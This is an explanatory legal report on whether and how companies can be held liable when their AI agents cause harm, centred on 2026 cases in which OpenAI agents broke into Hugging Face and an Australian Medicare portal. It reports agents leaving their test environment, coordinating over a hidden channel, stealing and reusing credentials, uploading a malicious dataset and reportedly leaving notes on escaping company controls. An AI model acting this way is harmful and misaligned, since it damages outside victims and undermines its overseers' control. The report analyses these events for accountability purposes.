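# Holding Wealthy Companies Liable for What Their AI Does: Legal Enforcement and Public Perception

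## What does it take to hold a company liable for what its AI did?

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. Courts and legislatures are now working out who has that duty when the immediate cause of the harm is an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. Usually, a developer builds the model, a deployer puts it into service, and a user gives it a task. The victim may be a customer of one of them or a third party who has no contract or dealings with the company.

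In such a case, a company can be clearly liable under the law and still lose nothing. The victim may never learn what caused the loss, or may decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it could bring in. Prosecutors may have other priorities. Even a court award may be too small, relative to the company's revenue, to change what the company does. Formal liability, which is what a party must answer for under the law as written, therefore differs from actual accountability, which is the payment, punishment or forced change that the party undergoes. Accountability can also occur without liability, as when a company settles a claim or withdraws a product after a scandal and no court finds that it broke a rule.

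The gap became a public issue in the summer of 2026, after agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law.

### Who brings the case, and what they must prove

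Schneier's question concerns criminal liability, which is only one of the routes by which a company can come to answer for a harm.

| Kind of liability | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | The injured person or business | That the company is legally responsible for the loss, as more likely than not | Damages paid to the victim; a court order to stop or change its conduct |
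| Criminal | A public prosecutor | Every element of the offence, usually including a state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | A fine and a criminal record; prison for individuals |
| Regulatory | A government agency or attorney general | Breach of a statute or rule, usually to the civil standard and often without proof of intent | Civil penalties, binding orders, sometimes a licence |

These routes overlap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act carries both criminal and civil liability, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out, so a prosecutor and a victim can each invoke it over the same event. Regulators also often sue in ordinary civil courts. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the plaintiff was the people of the state. The remedies listed in the title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* do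 not include damages for Hugging Face. A company can therefore pay a heavy penalty while its victim recovers nothing. It can also compensate a victim in full without any public authority examining its conduct.

Most civil claims over AI agents would rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) expected that plaintiffs would have to show that the AI laboratory neglected precautions that would have prevented or reduced a foreseeable harm. Harm is easier to foresee once it has happened before, so a company that can call the first break-in by an AI agent a surprise will struggle to say the same after repeated break-ins. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein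 & Selz, who warned that conduct that passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once the industry settles on common standards.

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but still has to prove that the defendant's activity, animal or product caused the harm. If it was a product, the victim normally also has to prove that it had a defect. Not having to prove carelessness makes a large difference to someone harmed by an AI agent, because the evidence of it is in the company's own test records and internal messages.

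Whether to require proof of fault is an old policy choice. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, wrote that the traditional rule limited liability to injuries, or at least dangers, that a prudent man might have foreseen. He added that a very large part of the community wanted certain classes of people to insure the safety of those they dealt with. The formal rule for workplace injuries required negligence by the employer, but Holmes had noticed that juries generally found for the worker whenever the judge let them decide. He called this a "concealed, half conscious battle" over legislative policy.

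Crimes usually require a mental element (*mens rea*), meaning that the accused must have intended the result, known of it or recklessly disregarded the risk. The federal hacking statute requires intent. If an agent breaks into a computer because that was the quickest way to finish a harmless task, prosecutors have to find intent among the people who built or ran it, and there may be none. Civil liability depends far less on motive. Holmes told the story of a parson who, three hundred years earlier, had preached about a man who helped to torture a martyr and then died in torment. The man was alive, heard the sermon and sued for defamation. The chief justice told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had spoken without malice. Holmes wrote that by his own day nobody doubted that a person could be liable for a plainly damaging falsehood without any ill will. Under the later rule,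 a technology company could likewise be liable even if its engineers all meant well.

State of mind does matter in civil law for punitive damages, which courts award beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety. English courts allow them only in narrow categories, and most continental European systems do not use them.

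### Why the AI system is not the defendant

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled on the status of AI systems, they have classed them as objects, so an AI agent cannot itself be sued there. When an object does damage, the law looks for a subject connected with it, such as the manufacturer of a faulty appliance or the owner of a dog. If there is none, the law treats the event as an "act of god".

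American suits against goods, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), only look like exceptions. Alexander and colleagues point out that nobody thought the casks had done wrong. Such a suit lets a court decide who may keep the goods when their owner is absent or unknown.

Courts routinely fine companies and order them to pay damages, even though companies are not human. The law made corporations into persons to manage complicated liability among the people who own and run them. A legislature could in principle do the same for AI systems, and Alexander and colleagues think that treating some future systems as mere objects will increasingly strain the law, since that approach works best for things that are predictable and under somebody's control. For now, though, a judgment against an AI agent would be worth nothing to a victim, because the agent has no bank account. Holding the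 agent liable instead of the company would also give companies a reason to hand risky work to software, which is why Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, calls the excuse of faulty AI a "massive handout" to business. An employer is liable for the mistakes of a human writer or doctor, and would escape that liability by replacing them with a cheaper machine. Victims therefore have to sue a person or a company, and the dispute in court is over whether the agent's act counts as the company's own.

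### From harm to accountability

Even a perfect legal claim works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the company, someone brings a case, the case succeeds, and the company pays the sanction. To prevent the next harm, the company must also change its conduct. Herbert Kritzer, a scholar of litigation, similarly describes lawsuits as developing through a series of stages with a barrier at each transition.

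The classic account of the early stages, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), divides the path from injury to dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising an experience as an injury. Shipyard workers who installed insulation had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they came to see their condition as a problem. Blaming is holding somebody at fault, such as the employer or the maker of the asbestos. Claiming is asking that party for a remedy. If the party refuses, offers less or stalls, there is a dispute, which may or may not reach a lawyer.

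Only a small fraction of injuries get that far, and Felstiner and colleagues stress that most drop out early, before they reach a court. They concluded that reforms such as fee waivers and small claims courts help people who have already turned an experience into a dispute, and may even widen the inequality they were meant to fix if poverty or lack of education stopped others at the naming stage.

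Harm by AI can easily go unnoticed or untraced at these early stages. A job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant, and so has no sign of having been harmed. Even when the injury is obvious, its source may not be. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew that the intruder came from OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (2026). The company that ran an agent is often best able to trace its actions, but it has the least to gain from doing so publicly.

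Then someone has to take the case, and lawyers turn many people away. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on consumer complaints in which the lawyer typically persuaded the client that the grievance was minor, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. Police, prosecutors and agencies also favour cases that add to their prestige or justify a larger budget, and discourage those that call for skills they lack. The plaintiff need not be the direct victim, however. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

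Some invented numbers make the effect of these stages visible. Suppose that the chance of anyone tracing a harm to the company is 0.5. Once someone has traced it, the chance that anybody brings a case is 0.4, and a case, once brought, succeeds with a chance of 0.5. The chance that the company is held liable is the product:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

Out of a hundred harms, then, fifty can be traced to the company, twenty become cases and ten end in a finding against it, even though all hundred might be equally clear breaches of the law. An observer who saw only the court cases would see plaintiffs win half the time and might think the system fairly healthy, because the other eighty harms never became cases.

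A reform would raise the overall chance most by bringing more traced harms to court. If every traced harm led to a case, the chance would rise to 0.25, whereas if plaintiffs won every case they brought, it would rise only to 0.2. In reality, the steps also affect one another. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings take cases they expect to win, so a legal defence that halves the chance of success, to 0.25, may also halve the chance that anyone sues, to 0.2. That one defence would then reduce the overall chance to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.025, a quarter of the original figure.

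The 0.1 also leaves out the last two steps. A company can appeal, negotiate a smaller sum or pass the bill to an insurer. Even if it pays, it may not change its conduct. Felstiner and colleagues observe that some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to make it differently, but the courts they describe award only money for unintentional wrongs. A demand for safety therefore ends as a payment to individuals, and the lawyer, whose fee comes out of that payment, has good reason to encourage this.

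### Does an unenforced duty count?

In the example, ninety out of a hundred breaches lead to no finding of liability. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the company had a legal duty in those ninety cases.

Holmes advised people who wanted to understand the law to look at it as a "bad man" does, a man who is indifferent to his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Such a man wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him, and for Holmes the law consisted only of "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A legal duty is a prediction that a court will make you suffer if you do, or fail to do, a certain thing. The bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax, since each is a sum paid for doing something. Holmes denied that this was cynicism, and he thought that practising law tended to make people good citizens. He wanted to keep lawyers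 from mistaking moral words for legal facts. Still, a corporation with shareholders to satisfy and lawyers to calculate its exposure resembles the bad man more closely than most people do, and on this view its duty shrinks as the chance of enforcement falls and disappears when that chance is zero.

The best-known reply came from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Hart wrote that a gunman who demands your wallet leaves you *obliged* to hand it over, but nobody would say that you *had an obligation* to. Obligation therefore cannot mean a threat or prediction of harm. He also objected, more simply, that people can say a man had a duty to report for military service even though he had bribed the police or the court and stood no chance of punishment. That would be a contradiction if duty meant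 likely punishment. More fundamentally, a breach of a rule is a *reason* for imposing a sanction, whereas on the predictive account it is only a sign that one may be coming.

Hart conceded that talk of duties would have little point in a society where offenders generally went unpunished. His claim was that in an individual case someone can have a duty without being likely to be punished for breaching it, so a company can be liable on paper and lose nothing. He also noted that in criminal law officials insist on performance or exact the penalty, while in civil law the injured individual may choose whether to insist, so a company can owe a debt that nobody claims.

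Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains that Hart's deepest objection to theories built on sanctions was that they leave out people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and criticise others who break it. He adds that this acceptance need not be moral and can come from habit or long-term self-interest. If enough managers at an AI company see safety rules this way, the company will take precautions even where no court would have punished it for skipping them. If they think like Holmes's bad man, the figure of 0.1 is what counts. Philosophy cannot settle which description fits a given company, but Holmes is the better guide to what a breach will cost. Hart's account explains why an unpunished breach is a failure of enforcement and not simply permitted behaviour.

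A third view holds that liability depends mostly on public expectations, because they determine who complains, whom prosecutors pursue and what companies fear. Felstiner and colleagues offer some support. After a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. The law on strip searches had not changed, but the callers had learned that what happened to them was a wrong and that somebody could be held responsible. This evidence is only suggestive, because the article does not record how many callers went on to make claims or how many won.

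In the earlier example, publicity might raise the chance of tracing to 0.9 and the chance of a case to 0.8. With the chance of success still at 0.5, the company's chance of liability would be 0.36, more than three times the original, with no change in the statutes.

Publicity cannot easily supply a missing element of the claim, so the hardest test for this third view is a notorious harm that fits the existing law badly. The agent intrusions of 2026 may be such a case. In October 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that experts and policymakers wanted the companies to face consequences, but that existing laws and regulations might offer no clear-cut way to impose them.

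## What followed when AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026?

Hugging Face runs an online library where AI researchers share models and data. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into its servers while OpenAI was testing its own models. Over the next five months, attorneys general, a senator and a non-profit law group took formal steps against OpenAI. By early December, none had led to a reported charge, penalty or judgment. An OpenAI agent had earlier got into an Australian government health website, which set off a larger political reaction even though the Australian prime minister called the harm minor.

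### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, described a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, had to complete a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, that measured their maximum cyber capability. OpenAI switched off the classifiers meant to stop high-risk cyber activity, according to the legal complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). There is an innocent reason for doing so, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks, but it also meant that agents with a hacking task were running with fewer restraints than usual.

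The agents then went outside the test. According to the complaint, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages over a hidden channel, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose servers held data that would help them score better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported matching numbers in an independent investigation published on 26 August. It also counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' unsanctioned message board. METR's view of events was incomplete, so much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, accused the company of giving the auditors too little detail and complained that they could see little of what led to the attack or what came after it.

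According to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the agents stole credentials, planted malicious files and reached parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that run its service. The victim's costs after such an intrusion are likely to be mostly staff time, because someone has to replace the credentials and check everything the intruder could have changed.

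Hugging Face did not at first know who the intruder was, but OpenAI's involvement was public by 24 July, the date of the Australian notice, so the intruder was identified within about three weeks. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. Its spokesperson told Kapko that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry". The spokesperson thus presented the problem as industry-wide, although OpenAI's own agents had carried out the intrusion.

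Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed intrusions of its own that affected three organisations. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other cases in which agents may have behaved problematically. An attack in May on RubyGems, a public store of code for Ruby programmers, was among the OpenAI incidents that came to light after July.

These earlier incidents bear on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the one in July. If OpenAI had not noticed by July what its agents did in May and June, a plaintiff would argue that reasonable care includes a company monitoring its own agents, especially when it has removed their safeguards.

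### The Australian Medicare portal

The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare but failed. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This happened early in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases this account on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

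OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". They told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the incident and 29 days after the internal record. The message arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it in a daily sweep about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

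In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, the case failed at the naming stage. For most of the summer, Australia had no complaint against anybody, because the only party that could have told it about the intrusion was the one responsible. Services Australia might never have found out if that party had not chosen to notify it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had noticed a break-in.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September and described it in a speech at the United Nations. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Hollingworth reported that three other government systems might be affected. Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese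 reveals*, 2026). The government set up a task force and considered referring the matter to the Australian Federal Police.

Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) gave reasons to doubt that the agent had hacked anything. Journalists at The Record, a cyber security news service, had examined archived copies of the portal's code. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but it also enabled guest access, which signed in any visitor automatically, and the site's code sent people who wanted the statistics to that guest entrance. Martin also found ordinary explanations for some of the more alarming details. The site may have published the internal file names that Albanese mentioned, and the files that the agent "wrote" to the server may have been chart images of the kind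 the portal generated on every request. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

OpenAI's notice of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, is hard to reconcile with the most innocent account, that the model only looked at a chart. OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read portions of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

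The two accounts are compatible, because the site may have let everybody in without a password and the agent may then have done things there that no ordinary visitor does. The agent's activity logs would show much of what happened, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote.

The evidence of an attack was clearer for other sites than for Medicare. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used genuine attack techniques in May and June against the Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico, and Data USA, a public statistics site. The agents were also doing routine data retrieval. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing, and that the review would take months.

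The open guest entrance could help OpenAI in court, because hacking offences generally depend on whether access was authorised. But on 28 September the company publicly apologised and conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A company that wants to keep doing business with a government may reasonably prefer apologising to arguing about whether the access was authorised.

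OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and again expressed regret before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Altman did not attend, which spared the company some of the publicity, as Pearlman (2026) observed in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. At the inquiry, the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

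The prime minister's department, PM&C, found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, though it called the company's later engagement constructive. The department recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, and it wanted "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". It also recommended exchanging staff with AI developers, working with OpenAI's task force for Australia, and trying to attract more of the developers' research to the country.

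These recommendations are in some tension. PM&C favours cooperation because the developers have the best view of what their models do, and the 83 days support this. But a government that depends on a company for information, and hopes to host its laboratories, has more to lose by prosecuting it. PM&C thought the firms' local presence would give the government leverage over them, but it could equally give the firms leverage over the government.

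On 10 November, ministers announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, including for failing to report cyber security incidents rapidly. They also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. At the press conference, Prime Minister Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Albanese whether the lack of criminal charges meant that OpenAI's conduct had been technically legal, and that he did not answer directly. Some AI experts in Australia had wanted the company prosecuted.

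By early December, no charges had been reported, and the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. New offences normally cover only later conduct, so the reforms prompted by the incident are unlikely to apply to OpenAI's role in it. So far, OpenAI had apologised, faced a day of hostile questions, and been left with the prospect of stricter rules that would also apply to its competitors.

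### What investigators and attorneys general have done

In the United States, state governments acted first. Early in August, fifteen state attorneys general formally notified OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. The attorneys general asked for any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape the company's controls. Such a notice does not accuse anyone of an offence, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one can expect a court to punish it.

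Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in early September and gave him until 1 October to provide internal communications and explain the reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions. He also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" A Senate subcommittee can embarrass a company and uncover facts that others can use, but it cannot fine or prosecute anyone.

Delaware's Department of Justice went further and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A subpoena is an order to hand over evidence, so the company has less choice about what investigators see. Delaware also has unusual power over OpenAI because both the OpenAI foundation and its commercial arm are Delaware corporations, and the same department had approved the company's conversion to a for-profit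 structure a year before.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of violating the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The intrusions became part of the case on 28 September, when Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI before any trial. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) and Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) covered the filing.

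According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Uthmeier wanted the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that, in support, he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into other organisations' servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge.

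Under consumer protection law, Florida does not have to answer the hardest question in a hacking case, which is whether a person intended the break-in, if it can show that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. But the remedy fits the wrong less closely, because Hugging Face's servers were not a product sold to Floridians, and an order against developing new models would reach far beyond Florida and anything the company told its customers there. Courts grant temporary injunctions sparingly, usually only when the plaintiff is likely to win and the harm cannot wait for trial. Uthmeier's best argument for urgency is that the incidents continued.

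California's attorney general sued in November. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The article added that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. If they are right, the Act would not cover the setting in which the Hugging Face attack happened. Reuters (2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

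| Body | Legal power | Date in 2026 | Step | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida attorney general | State consumer protection law | June and 28 September | Lawsuit, then a request for a temporary injunction | No reported ruling |
| Fifteen state attorneys general | Enforcement of state law | Early August | Notice to preserve records | No reported joint lawsuit |
| US Senate subcommittee | Congressional oversight | Early September | Demand for documents by 1 October | No power to punish |
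| Australian government and parliament | Parliamentary inquiry, official review, possible police referral | September to November | Hearing, review and plans for new laws | No reported charge |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | October to December | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; formal investigations reportedly planned | No reported fine |
| Delaware Department of Justice | Investigative subpoena | Reported 2 November | Demand for evidence | No reported lawsuit |
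| California attorney general | Civil suit for the people of the state | November | Lawsuit seeking abatement, an injunction and civil penalties | No reported judgment |

Large civil cases against companies commonly take years, so after five months the empty last column is weak evidence that OpenAI will escape a sanction. It is better evidence of which kinds of accountability come quickly. Within weeks, publicity had led to an apology in Australia and a technical report on Hugging Face, while the bodies that can compel payment were still collecting documents or waiting for a judge.

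Both lawsuits in the table are civil, and none of the bodies listed had brought a criminal charge, although Schneier's original question was about criminal law. Nothing listed would compensate Hugging Face.

### The victim that did not sue

Hugging Face has the most straightforward claim, since the agents broke into its computers and it paid for the cleanup. But when a lawsuit over the intrusion came at the end of September, Hugging Face was not a party to it. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for its rogue systems.

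A company in Hugging Face's position has commercial reasons not to sue. The losses it could recover may be small compared with the cost of suing one of the world's richest technology companies. Litigation would also let OpenAI's lawyers ask how well Hugging Face had secured its own systems, which a business that stores other people's models would not want to answer in public. The two companies also need each other. Hugging Face's library depends on AI developers publishing their work there, and OpenAI released downloadable models through it in 2025.

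A decision like that can make sense for the victim but leave others worse off. If the injured party would rather keep a business relationship, a clear breach goes unexamined, and other potential victims lose the precedent and warning that a judgment would have given.

### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, did sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's anti-hacking statute. The agents had not broken into LASST's own computers, so the group could not sue as a hacking victim. It relied instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a business practice that breaks another law as unfair competition.

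LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", deliberately avoiding confirmation of what they suspected. According to Lotz, its evidence includes OpenAI's decisions to disable the cyber guardrails and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. People made both decisions, which helps a plaintiff who wants to avoid arguing about how a model works internally. LASST also cites a California law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI acted on its own.

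LASST also argues in its complaint that it is unfair for a company to impose the harms of its own unsafe decisions on outsiders. One example is a letter that OpenAI and other technology leaders had signed, urging organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The signatories were asking potential victims to pay for protection against a danger that the signatories had helped create. The letter is more defensible than LASST allows, because attackers will use capable AI whatever OpenAI does.

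The difficulty for LASST is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered an injury of its own. Almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law until 2004, when the state's voters restricted private suits to plaintiffs who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. LASST says it meets this test because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the intrusion.

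*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is a good precedent for that argument. A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the California Supreme Court held that such spending can count as lost money or property. The court required that the organisation have a genuine mission before the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the spending be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit. LASST may have trouble meeting the last condition because it is a group of lawyers whose business is legal advocacy, which is harder to distinguish from preparing a lawsuit than a medical association's work helping its members deal with an insurer. OpenAI will probably argue that much of what LASST did about Hugging Face was preparation for this case.

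Filing in a state court probably mattered too. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court by paying for research and advocacy against a defendant's conduct. California's courts do not have to follow the federal rule on standing, so a lawsuit based on the same facts has a better chance there.

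LASST seeks an order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. It does not ask for damages, because the Unfair Competition Law allows private plaintiffs only an injunction or the return of money that the defendant took from them. A win for LASST would therefore cost OpenAI nothing directly, apart from legal fees. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

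The wording of that order could limit its effect. The law already forbids OpenAI to hack into other people's computers, and judges are wary of injunctions that only repeat the law. The word "knowingly" would also let OpenAI argue that it had not breached the order if agents broke out again and no employee had expected it. Still, if OpenAI did breach an injunction, a judge could fine it for contempt of court, and the plaintiff would not have to bring a new case. OpenAI would also struggle to claim surprise at a danger that a court had specifically ordered it to avoid. An order about development practices, such as a ban on running hacking tests without effective containment, would be easier to enforce than one that depends on what anybody knew.

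OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident and said it had taken a series of actions in response, but its spokesperson called the lawsuit "completely without merit". Those actions may help OpenAI in court, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm and a defendant can argue that it has already fixed the problem. LASST responds by citing the other incidents, from RubyGems to the Australian websites, as evidence that the agents will probably break out again.

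By early December, there was no reported ruling in the case, including on LASST's standing to sue. If the court accepts the group as a plaintiff, the lawsuit can move to the exchange of evidence, and LASST could demand the internal records that Hawley said the outside auditors never properly saw. If the court rejects the group, any private case over the Hugging Face intrusion will have to come from Hugging Face or someone else the agents directly harmed.

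## Can the law treat an AI agent's act as the company's own?

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, a claim against the company behind it usually requires showing that the agent's act counts as the company's act and that the company had the state of mind the rule requires. Courts attribute acts to companies fairly readily, since software is an object and somebody runs it. State of mind is harder to establish, because the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a mind, and it looks for a company's state of mind in its employees, who may have known nothing about the break-in. A company's exposure therefore depends largely on how much intention or knowledge each rule requires, and criminal law requires the most.

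### The elements of the federal hacking offences

Four of the offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the US criminal code, could fit an agent that breaks into a server and changes things there. The three damage offences in the table follow the official text published by GovInfo (2014).

| Clause | Conduct | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
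| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intention | None required |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowledge of the sending | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intention | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intention | None required |

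Prosecutors would have little trouble proving most of these elements in the Hugging Face case. The statute protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every machine on the internet. Access is also clear. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a detailed account of the LASST complaint, the agents used leaked credentials to request private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

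Nobody at Hugging Face had authorised this. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the related phrase "exceeds authorized access" by asking, roughly, whether the relevant part of the computer was open or closed to the user. Agents that use leaked credentials have entered a part that was closed to them. The Medicare portal would be a much harder case because of its automatic guest login.

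Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Hugging Face reported that it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret keys and hire outside forensic specialists. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, from the legal news site Above the Law, cites this work and argues that the harm was more than enough to count as damage.

The remaining obstacle is intention. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggests a way around it through clause (a)(5)(B), which mentions recklessness. The lawyers argue that a company acts recklessly if it gives a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, disables the safeguards and leaves a connection to outside networks.

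The clause is hard to apply here because it requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lists as the first element that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization". The jury considers whether the defendant recklessly impaired anything only after that. Switching off the safeguards is evidence that OpenAI took a risk that its agents would get into other people's computers, but not that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to.

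### Two precedents for programs that went too far

Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. The older is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying worm to demonstrate how weak network security was. To avoid clogging computers, the worm checked whether each one already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even when a computer reported having one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each installation.

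Morris argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The court held that "intentionally," in the version of the statute then in force, applied only to the access. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

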